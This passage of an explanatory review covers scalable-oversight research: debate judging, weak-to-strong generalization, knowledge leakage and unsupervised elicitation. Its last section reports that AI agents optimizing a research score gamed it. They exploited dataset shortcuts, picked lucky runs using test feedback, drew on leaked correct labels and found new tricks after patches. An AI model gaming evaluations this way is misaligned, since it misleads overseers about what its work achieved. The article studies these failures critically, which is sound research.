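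The 12 errors on TruthfulQA were more varied. Six involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer, and one could not be settled by better reasoning because it required outside information.

On hidden-text tasks, arguments may matter less than they seem to. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' results on QuALITY, verified quotes alone helped the judge more than quotes combined with arguments. Real overseers may have no equivalent of the tool that verified the quotes.

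The effect of stronger debaters also depended on the task. When the text was hidden, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as in the earlier tournament on QuALITY. When nothing was hidden, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy changed little. All the debaters still did better when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill.

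Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy when the model chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. Judges who heard only a consultant tended to accept its choice, whether right or wrong. Judges who heard a debate rejected wrong choices much more often but also rejected some right ones.

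On hidden-text tasks, overall accuracy was higher with consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did worse with debate. Debate would have looked better if the model had been wrong more often.

Researchers had prompted all of these models to debate without training them to win. The judges had probably practiced answering questions far more than judging debates, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that some training in judging would help.

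### Weak labels for eight abilities

Burns and colleagues found that performance gap recovered (PGR) differed between chess, language and reward modelling. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained a single student on eight kinds of task at once, including school maths, logic, planning, fact-checking and questions about time. Their main experiments used Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

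Students outperformed their supervisors on average, and one student trained on all eight tasks did about as well as separate students trained on one task each. With the smallest supervisor, plain training recovered about 30% of the performance gap. The researchers' method recovered about 50%. It trained the student first on all the weak labels, then on a subset that another model had selected as more useful.

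Zhou and colleagues then replaced the labels for maths with worse ones from a smaller model. The student's performance on the other seven tasks hardly changed. The same was true when they weakened the labels for logic and common sense, or removed those tasks from training.

This independence is convenient for developers, because poor supervision in one area doesn't seem to harm performance in the others. But good supervision in one area didn't seem to help the others either. If removing the maths labels doesn't hurt performance on logic tasks, those labels weren't improving it. Researchers who hope that accurate labels on easy-to-grade tasks will improve behaviour elsewhere would need to show this directly.

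### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

Even within one kind of task, a supervisor may have to label data that differs from the data it learned from, which is called distribution shift. For example, a radiologist used to one scanner may misread images from another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested how distribution shift affects PGR.

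In one experiment, weak image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs labelled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur. Student models then learned from those labels. On 11 of the 19 kinds, the student did worse than its supervisor. Without the corruption, students recovered much of the performance gap.

Their other image experiments used naturally occurring shifts. The PGRs below are calculated from the average accuracies in the paper. Jeon and colleagues give a slightly lower figure of 0.04 for the wildlife photographs.

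| Images | What changed for the supervisor | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| Wildlife photographs | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 0.06 |
| Tissue scans | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 0.03 |
| Satellite images | Time period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −0.01 |

The tasks in this table differ in more than the shift, so the corruption experiment is the cleaner comparison. Still, recovering 3 of a possible 51 points on the wildlife photographs is very poor.

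Jeon and colleagues improved on it by using several supervisors and letting the student learn which to trust. With three supervisors, this method reached an average PGR of 0.16 on the three shifted image tasks, compared with 0.10 for averaging the supervisors' labels. They call this a 55% improvement. Accuracy rose by a little over 2 points, and the student remained about 32 points below the ceiling.

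The comparison is less clear for text. The models classified the sentiment of Amazon reviews written either by reviewers like those in the supervisor's training data or by new reviewers.

| Supervisor and student | Reviewers | Points gained by the student | Distance to the ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B | Familiar | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.31 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B | New | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.11 |
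| Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 7B | Familiar | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 7B | New | 1.4 | 4.4 | 0.30 |

PGR fell sharply for both pairs, mainly because the distance to the ceiling grew. The Llama student gained almost as much as before and the Qwen student gained more, but the students with new reviewers had more training examples, which may have increased their gains. More ability went unused under the shift, but the weak labels did not necessarily become less helpful.

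### Cows, camels and rare cases

A supervisor can also learn a shortcut. Cows in photographs usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak classifier may rely partly on the background, which fails for a cow on sand. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied how such shortcuts affect the student.

In their analysis, the important quantity is the share of unusual cases, such as cows on sand. Let *l* be this share in the supervisor's training data, *u* its share in the student's data and *t* its share in the test. In the simplest version of the theory, where the student has plenty of weak labels and represents backgrounds in a completely different way from its supervisor, the student's improvement is proportional to:

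*A* + *B* × [(*t* − *l*)² − (*u* − *l*)²]

*A* is the benefit from smoothing out random errors in the labels, and *B* measures how distinct the unusual cases are. If the supervisor and student see the same share of unusual cases, the last term is zero and the student always improves.

Suppose instead that unusual examples make up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data. The bracket is then 0.01 − 0.09, or −0.08. If *B* is more than 12.5 times *A*, the student does worse than its supervisor, and adding more weak labels will not fix this.

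The researchers found a similar pattern on four image datasets. When the supervisor had seen few unusual cases or none, students improved most if their own data was just as unbalanced. Making only the students' data more balanced reduced the gain, although balanced data normally helps.

A second round of training used the examples where the student was most confident and a loss that penalised disagreement with wrong labels less severely. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and imbalances. The failure is therefore partly fixable, but a PGR measured on data with one mix of cases may not hold for another.

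### What an average hides

Suppose that a student learns three tasks from weak labels.

| Task | Distance from supervisor to ceiling | PGR | Points recovered | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 70 | – | 22 | 48 |

The average PGR is 0.47, but the student recovered only 22 of the 70 points in the combined gap, a pooled share of 0.31. If tasks A and C swapped their PGRs, the average would still be 0.47, but the pooled share would rise to 0.61.

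The average weights all tasks equally, while the pooled share gives more weight to tasks with large gaps. Either can be reasonable. Someone worried about safety would probably care most about task C, which accounts for three quarters of the missing points, but neither number shows that the student recovered just a tenth of the gap there.

Average judge accuracy can also mask differences between tasks. Kenton and colleagues' five tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge range from school maths to common misconceptions, and a small average effect could combine a benefit on one with harm on another. But separate results are noisy, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way for 128 questions at 70% accuracy. Reducing it to 3 points takes roughly 900 questions per task. Researchers who can't test that many should still publish the separate results, with their margins of error,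 beside the average.

### Choosing tasks on which a method can work

Researchers have good reason to start with favourable tasks, because they learn little about a method when it fails on a task where neither model has any relevant knowledge. Liu and colleagues chose image datasets fairly close to what their models had seen in pre-training, because weak-to-strong training needs models that already represent the task usefully.

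Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, support this reasoning. They tested hundreds of partly trained versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models and found that the models outperformed their weak supervisors only after enough pre-training. In their theory, the pre-training data must also suit the later task.

The objection to using favourable tasks is that people soon treat the results as claims about oversight in general. "Debate raises accuracy from 48% to 76%" is true of one model judging stories it can't see, but someone who reads only the headline won't know how much the gain depends on that condition.

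Reported gains also depend on whether researchers choose the tasks before or after seeing the results. Suppose a method has no effect, but chance makes its measured gain vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who tries 20 tasks and reports the best three will show an average gain of about 7 points. Choosing tasks by a property measured beforehand, such as closeness to the pre-training data, avoids this problem.

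So the defence is sound for research into whether a method can work at all, as long as researchers report the condition they used to choose tasks alongside the result. It doesn't justify leaving out tasks that met the condition but gave disappointing scores.

### Changes a robust result should survive

A robust method doesn't need the same score everywhere, and it can't close a gap that doesn't exist. It should still beat the strongest simple baseline, by more than chance would explain, after changes such as these:

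- **New material with the same handicap.** A method that helps with hidden stories should also help with hidden encyclopedia articles. Debate did so for three of Kenton and colleagues' four judges.
- **A different handicap.** This matters for any claim about oversight in general. With nothing hidden, debate has not reliably beaten the judge's own answer.
- **The loss of a special aid.** If real overseers won't have a quote checker, the method should work without one.
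- **Data that the supervisor hasn't seen before.** Plain weak-to-strong training failed this on 11 of 19 image corruptions.
- **A different share of rare cases.** Researchers should vary this share separately for supervisor, student and test, and report accuracy on the rare cases alone, since a student can improve on ordinary photographs of cows while getting worse at recognising one on sand.

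## Leakage of knowledge the supervisor is meant to lack

A method can still score well after all of these changes only because of leakage, which means that a model, a judge or a researcher has information the experiment assumes they lack. In the experiment with planted security flaws, an obvious case would be a non-programmer having seen the list of flaws. Most real cases are harder to spot, and they affect the three measures differently.

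| Route | Example | What it inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers in the pretraining data | The strong student has read many forum answers to science questions like those in the test | PGR |
| Test questions in the training data | The assistant has seen the exam questions with their answers | The sandwiching gain over unaided people, and often PGR |
| An assistant or judge that already knows | The judge remembers the story that it isn't supposed to see | Assisted accuracy and judge accuracy |
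| Weak labels that carry stronger information | The weak supervisor learned from a stronger model's answers | PGR |
| Ground truth used to choose a method | Researchers try many settings and keep the one with the best test score | All three |

### The pretraining-leakage argument

Burns and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. Their argument goes as follows:

1. People wrote much of the text that strong models train on, and it includes their answers to tasks like those in the experiments. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models had seen simple science questions similar to those in SciQ.
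2. The strong student has therefore already observed people doing these tasks well.
3. A superhuman model may never observe anyone using its most important abilities, because no person has them. It may develop them indirectly, for example through reinforcement learning.
4. Such latent abilities are probably harder to elicit than abilities the model has seen in its training text.

If all this is right, PGR on today's tasks overstates how much weak supervision will recover from superhuman models.

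The claim that the training text contains human answers is hard to dispute. The claim that latent abilities are harder to elicit is less secure, and Burns and colleagues support it only with intuition. They also ran one experiment without this kind of leakage, in which AlexNet supervised image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures and had never seen a category label. These models still recovered about half of the gap, so weak-to-strong generalization does not require human labels in pretraining. But an unlabelled photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a superhuman ability may be harder to find in the data.

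Labelled pretraining can distort results in image recognition. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that, after pretraining with labels, training only a network's last layer worked better than training the whole network. This advantage disappeared when the pretraining used only images, which the paper presents as evidence that labelled pretraining had leaked information about the test.

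Burns and colleagues also offer a good reply to the leakage argument. For alignment, a weak supervisor only has to elicit what a strong model already knows, not teach it anything new. So a strong model that draws on its pretraining is doing what the researchers want.

This reply seems right about what should count as success, but it doesn't show that latent knowledge will be as easy to elicit. It also doesn't show that the weak labels elicited the knowledge, though researchers can already test whether they did.

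### What the student knows without weak labels

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 81% after training on the supervisor's labels. PGR is 21/30, or 0.70. But before that training, the same student scores 78% when prompted with the questions. Prompting alone therefore recovers 18 of the 30 points, or 0.60, and the weak labels add only 3 points, or 0.10.

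The 78% is a no-supervision baseline, a score the student reaches without labels from anyone. From that baseline, the student gained 3 of the remaining 12 points, or 0.25 of the gap.

This correction can also favour the weak labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the students scored 75.1% before weak-to-strong training and 82.5% after it. The supervisors scored 79.2%, and the ceiling was 86.3%. PGR calculated from these averages is 0.46. But the students started below their supervisors, and measured from their own starting point, they gained 7.4 of the 11.2 points needed to reach the ceiling, or 0.66.

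Burns and colleagues tried prompting on seven of their language tasks. It worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as finetuning on many tasks. When the prompt used weak labels instead, the largest students matched or beat plain finetuning on weak labels, although finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better. The knowledge was therefore fairly easy to elicit from the large students, which also had the highest PGRs on language tasks. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. If so, prompting may work less well on latent abilities.

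### Labels that a model makes for itself

A simple prompt can also badly underestimate what a model knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training data. The work came largely from Anthropic, and the method, internal coherence maximization, runs as follows:

1. A search program gives random labels to about eight examples, such as "true" or "false" for a proposed solution to a maths problem.
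2. It picks another example, and the model chooses the most likely label given all the labels so far.
3. The program repairs contradictions, since two different answers to one problem can't both be right.
4. It keeps the new label if the whole set now scores higher. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a label that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a bad start.
5. Once the search ends, the model trains on the labels.

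The score that the program tries to raise is:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others. It is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model has learned. The contradiction term prevents trivial solutions, such as labelling everything true.

| Task | Simple prompt | Trained on own labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on reference labels |
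|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (ground truth) |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (ground truth) |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Telling which blog post a man wrote | – | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (ground truth) |

All the models in the table are pretrained Llama models, and guessing scores about 50% on the last two tasks. On TruthfulQA, the model appears to know little when prompted, but training it on its own labels brings its accuracy within about a point of training on ground truth. If a weakly supervised student scored 88% there, the weak labels would have raised accuracy by 28 points compared with prompting, but lowered it by 3 compared with training on the model's own labels.

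The blog task bears directly on the leakage argument, because people scored only 60% on it. The model had an ability that the human labellers lacked, and the researchers elicited it without supervision. (Bloggers often mention their own gender, so the pretraining text may still have made this ability easier to learn.)

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its reward model was trained on 5,000 pairs of replies that the pretrained model had labelled. Judged by another Anthropic reward model, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels on average. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. When the two Claude 4 Sonnet reward models were tested directly, the human-supervised one was more accurate on average, so human labels still had some benefit.

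"Unsupervised" describes only the labelling stage. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) points out that methods of this kind are semi-supervised if pretraining counts as part of the process. The high scores therefore don't show whether the model's knowledge came from human answers in its training text.

Wen and colleagues give several reasons not to worry much about leaked test answers. One is that the data for the Claude assistant wasn't in that model's pretraining text. A weaker one is that simple prompting scored close to chance. The same models reached 77% and 91% without external labels, so a poor score from a prompt doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge or never saw the answers.

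The method fails when nothing leads the model to the right concept. Wen and colleagues paired poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as the "better" poem. Without labels, the model did no better than guessing. Such a task is useful for testing weak supervision, because any success has to come from the labels.

Real tasks can have the opposite problem, where another feature stands out more than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models whether political statements were accurate. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They also tested the methods on training sets made up almost entirely of safe computer commands, and on mixtures of maths with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method was reliable on any of these challenges.

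A low no-supervision baseline can therefore mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the method found something other than that knowledge. Canavan and colleagues include another useful baseline, a prompt with several randomly labelled examples. These show the model the format of the task but none of the answers, so any advantage of weak labels over random ones comes from the information in the weak labels.

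### Students at different stages of pretraining

Another way to study the student's prior knowledge is to vary the amount of pretraining. Yao and colleagues used 154 versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 317 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, saved at different points in pretraining. The tasks were to choose the more helpful or the less harmful of two replies, and they averaged the results over five random seeds. Models with about a billion parameters supplied the weak labels.

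The Pythia students failed to beat their supervisor at roughly the first 15 checkpoints, then improved and levelled off above its accuracy, with some fluctuation. The supervision was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from pretraining.

Yao and colleagues also checked how well a linear classifier could read the right answer from each version's internal activations. On the harmlessness task, the classifier's performance explained about 90% of the variation in the Pythia students' accuracy (R² ≈ 0.90). A strong correlation is expected because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of frozen models. Still, the result shows that the weak labels could only select among features that pretraining had already produced.

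The study can't show whether those features came from reading human judgements of similar replies or from a broader understanding of language. Researchers would have to pretrain matching models with and without the relevant text to find out. This is expensive for a large model, and it is hard to decide which text is relevant.

### Memorised test questions

A model that has seen the test itself has a more specific advantage than one that has learned the subject. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 0.50. If the large model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and the small one hasn't, the student's score rises to 80% and the ceiling to 92%. PGR then rises to 20/32, or 0.63, although the weak labels are no better.

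In sandwiching, if the model has memorised the test, its accuracy as an assistant rises, and so does the gain of assisted people over unaided people. The gain over the model alone is less likely to rise, because memorisation also raises the model's own score.

*Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) warned that leaked test data can sharply raise scores. It added that leaks are hard to rule out because test writers often take their material from public web pages and scientific papers that developers also use for training.

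*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) searched for leaked questions in MMLU and another benchmark. Models didn't always answer the leaked questions correctly, so exposure alone doesn't show how much leakage inflates a score. Under one of the paper's two definitions, a question counts as leaked only if the detector flags it and the model answers it correctly.

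Removing only the flagged questions that a model answered correctly can make a clean model look contaminated. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and a faulty detector flags 100 at random. The model will have answered about 70 of the flagged questions correctly. Removing those 70 lowers its score from 70% to 67.7% (630 of 930), even though nothing leaked. Removing every flagged question avoids this bias.

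### Judges who already know

Judge accuracy is weak evidence that a debate helped if the judge already knew the answer. Without arguments, the model judge in Khan and colleagues' QuALITY experiment did no better than guessing, so there was no sign that it remembered the stories. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 already knew most of the answers, so the debates contributed little to its high final accuracy.

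Bowman and colleagues excluded the strongest unaided participant in each group for a similar reason. An assistant that can produce the correct answers also inflates assisted accuracy, because people can copy them.

### Weak labels with too much in them

Researchers sometimes create an artificial weak supervisor by taking correct labels and reversing some at random. Burns and colleagues tried this and found that students became much more accurate than the labels. If 70 of every 100 labels are right and the mistakes are random, most similar examples will have the correct label, so a student that learns the general pattern learns the truth. A real supervisor's mistakes follow patterns, which the student can also learn. Randomly reversed labels therefore give the student more information about the correct answers than a real supervisor's labels would, and the study's PGR will be too high.

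Other training data can carry similar information. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people or stronger models may have written some of the chatbot replies used in their extra reward-modelling step, so the student could have learned from examples better than anything the weak supervisor would produce. Using only replies from weaker models would avoid this.

Goel and colleagues tried to separate what the student already knew from what it learned from its supervisor. They looked at two groups of test questions:

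- Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It can't have learned these answers from its supervisor, so they reflect elicited knowledge.
- Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor passed on.

The 42.2% is probably too high as a measure of transfer. Two training runs of the same model make somewhat different mistakes, so a second ceiling model would also have answered some of those questions correctly. Still, weak supervisors can apparently have knowledge that a stronger model lacks. This is a normal part of supervision unless the knowledge came from a stronger model that a real supervisor wouldn't have, in which case it is leakage.

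### Models that make the same mistakes

When one model checks another, their agreement is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Accurate models agree often by chance, so Goel and colleagues start from a measure that subtracts this agreement:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they instead share 70 of the 100 mistakes each makes on a 1,000-question test, they agree on 94%, and error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. The paper's own measure, CAPA, also accounts for the models' confidence and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

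In one experiment, nine models used only their own knowledge to judge 39 models' free-text answers to a pool of 8,707 questions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled theirs, even after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

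This bias inflates a score whenever a model is used to help determine what counts as correct. For example, Wen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the reasoning in maths solutions when they created their ground-truth labels. They tested Llama models, which lowers the risk of shared mistakes, but a Claude model scored against the same labels might have an unfair advantage.

In weak-to-strong training, students seem to gain less on tasks where their mistakes are more similar to their supervisors'. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, a second AI opinion will become less informative as models improve. These findings are correlations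 from multiple-choice tests, and the study didn't cover debate. A debate opponent might expose a shared mistake, unless it makes the same one.

### The answer key in the researchers' hands

Ground truth can also influence an experiment through the people running it. Burns and colleagues write that they scored students against ground truth many times while developing their methods. To limit this influence, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project, and tuned their training settings only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets. The confidence loss produced its large improvement with GPT-4 as the student, so repeated tuning alone is unlikely to explain it.

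The reward-modelling results from Burns and colleagues show how much access to ground truth can change a result. Extra training on conversations, combined with stopping at the point where ground-truth performance was best, raised PGR from about 0.1 to between 0.3 and 0.4. If they had not ruled out this kind of stopping as cheating, their most worrying result would have looked about as good as those for language and chess.

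Smaller choices can also use ground-truth labels. Contrast-consistent search, an older unsupervised method, looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates statements from their negations, but it doesn't determine which side is true. Canavan and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, choose the side that agrees better with ground truth. This turns a score of 40% into 60%, so even a useless method can't score below chance. Wen and colleagues also used the network layer where this method performed best on each task, and it still scored 10 to 28 points below their own method. Because the leak helped the competing method, it strengthens their conclusion.

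Held-out tasks lose their value with use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that researchers who evaluate on a supposedly unseen domain are already using it, although they need some way to monitor progress. A program that can send thousands of guesses to a scoring service could use up a held-out test much faster than a person could.

### What each check misses

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
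|---|---|---|
| Best score without labels | Gains that owe little to the supervisor | Knowledge that the chosen prompt or method fails to reach |
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Memorised test questions | Skills and facts learned from older human answers |
| Judge's accuracy without arguments | Judges who already know the answer | Memories that come back when the judge reads a quote |
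| Overlap in mistakes | Judges or supervisors that are not independent | The reason for the overlap, and mistakes that the answer key shares |
| A record of where the weak labels came from | Labels based on a stronger model or on ground truth | Stronger models' text in the supervisor's own pretraining |
| Held-out models and tasks | Methods fitted to the test | Leaks common to all the tasks, such as human answers in pretraining |

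Writing new questions prevents only some leakage. The student cannot have memorized a biology question written yesterday, but the question may depend on a fact that textbooks have explained for decades, and the student can still rely on the many human explanations of that fact in its training data. Questions about events after the training data ends avoid this problem, but the student may then have no relevant knowledge to elicit, and a low PGR would be weak evidence about the supervision.

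## What happened when AI agents optimized the score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen et al., April 2026), AI agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) and could query a held-out test without limit. The best PGR rose from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days, which would mean that weak supervision had become almost as good as training on correct answers.

### Nine agents and one number

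The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Their task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, which is similar to the reward-modelling task on which Burns and colleagues had their weakest results.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23.

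Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with its own workspace, the code for the existing methods, and a forum where it could read the others' findings. The workspaces contained no correct labels. Each agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The test included questions from the datasets used in training and from two other datasets, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

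The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours. The bill for computing and model use was about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison with people is only rough, because the two groups worked under different conditions. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the people's code. So the experiment is good evidence that agents can search cheaply through many ideas, but much weaker evidence that they are better researchers than people.

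Each agent had a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still reached almost three times the human PGR, which is somewhat below 0.7, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study.

### One high-scoring method, step by step

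Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The best of the five had a PGR of 0.93 and works roughly like this:

1. The student reads each pair of replies in both orders. Contrast-consistent search then finds a direction in its activations that should separate better replies from worse ones, and the method treats as "better" the end that agrees with the weak supervisor on most examples.
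2. The method compares these verdicts with the weak labels. Examples on which the two agree get a high weight. Those on which they disagree get very little, because at least one of the two must be wrong.
3. The student trains once on a new sample of the data, in which examples with high weights appear more often.
4. The method tries small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make it more confident and more consistent.
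5. It repeats all this with 16 random seeds, drops the most extreme predictions and averages the rest.

The consistency in step 4 has a simple formula. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the student gives to the first reply, and *p*₂ the probability that it gives to whichever reply comes first after the two swap places. Then:

consistency = 1 − |*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂)|

Suppose a student gives 0.9 to the reply shown first. If it gives 0.1 to the first reply after the order is swapped, it has picked the same reply both times, and its consistency is 1. If it gives 0.9 again, it is picking whichever reply comes first, and its consistency is 0.2. The method multiplies consistency by a measure of confidence.

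None of these steps uses a correct label. The weak supervisor only settles which end of the direction means "better" and influences which examples count most. The rest comes from the student's own knowledge, and Burns and colleagues would accept that as elicitation. But the method then depends on quality being what stands out most in the student's activations, because a student that always preferred the longer reply would also be perfectly consistent.

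### Moving the methods to other tasks and models

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to datasets for checking maths solutions and computer code. They could adjust each method's settings but not add or remove parts of it.

The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but a negative one on code, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor. This method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before any training, which were much weaker on code.

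A PGR of 0.47 is still about double what the researchers' own tuning achieved on code, so the best method carried over to some extent. The maths result is harder to interpret. The researchers had reserved maths and code for these transfer tests because agents kept finding ways to solve both without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge, so neither dataset is ideal for confirming a method.

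The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method. In the technical post, Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, well below the 0.97 and 0.93 of other methods. The technical post is more specific, so it is probably right. If it is, no one has reported testing the top-scoring method on a production model.

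The method with a PGR of 0.78 tries to correct the weak labels before the student trains on them. It uses several prompts to ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, and estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of example. It then combines the model's answers with these error estimates using Bayes' rule, trains the student on the result, and repeats the process with the student's improved predictions.

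Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, the weak supervisor picks B, and the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples. The odds on A start at 4 to 1. The supervisor's disagreement multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, which leaves about 2.7 to 1, or 73%, so the method picks A despite the weak label. If the strong model had given A only 52%, the same calculation would leave A at 42%, and the method would pick B.

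Something like the second case seems to have happened with Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues report that the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw the preferences out because they had the model answer only "A" or "B", without reasoning first.

### Scores that the agents had not earned

Some high scores in the April study came from tricks unrelated to weak supervision. The agents exploited shortcuts in the datasets, selected lucky runs by their test results, and used correct labels that leaked through the scoring system. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to patch the environment.

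Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. Limiting submissions would not have helped much, because the agents rationed their attempts. The tricks disappeared only under very strict limits, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

By a rough calculation, if agents submit 500 equally good methods and chance gives each PGR a standard deviation of 0.05, honest selection of the best one will inflate its score by about 0.15. For luck alone to raise the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.24, which is implausible for a test of reasonable size. Selection probably inflated the 0.97 but didn't produce most of it. The inflation could be larger if agents built each new method on the luckiest earlier one, which this calculation doesn't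 cover.

Tests on unfamiliar data did not reliably expose the shortcuts either. On maths and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on questions meant to be out of distribution, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend letting agents work on several datasets at once, then testing their methods on entirely new ones.

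### Is evaluation the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical where researchers can tell from a number whether a method worked. They think the hard part of alignment research is shifting from having ideas and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting. Anthropic adds that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying.

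Anthropic also hopes to use a good weak-to-strong method to train the agents themselves to judge research that is harder to grade, such as the quality of a project plan. The method would have to work across many domains, so the transfer results matter a lot. A method that works only on the data where the agents found it would be useless for this purpose.

The sceptical reading, that the score rose but nobody got a method they could use elsewhere, is somewhat too harsh. The best method also worked on maths and, less well, on code. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* featured the failed production trial in its headline, saying that the results vanished in production. But the trial tested only one idea, probably not the best one, and a gain within the noise doesn't show that the true effect is zero.

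But the sceptics are right about what the study has established so far. Anthropic itself says that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given. The reported successes all involve two small models, and the only reported attempt to go beyond them produced no measurable gain. I would treat the 0.97 as the result of a very good search on one test, and the 0.47 on code as a better guide to how the method might do on a new task.

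In the April study, people chose PGR and the agents optimized it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect agents eventually to propose the metrics too. A flaw in such a metric would then affect all later research that optimizes it. They also argue that training agents to win human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice, even if the agents have no hidden agenda.

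If they are right, people would still have to judge whether a higher score reflects a safer model or only better optimization of the score, even if the work moves from ideas to evaluation. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the questions on which human judgement is unreliable.

### The August follow-up

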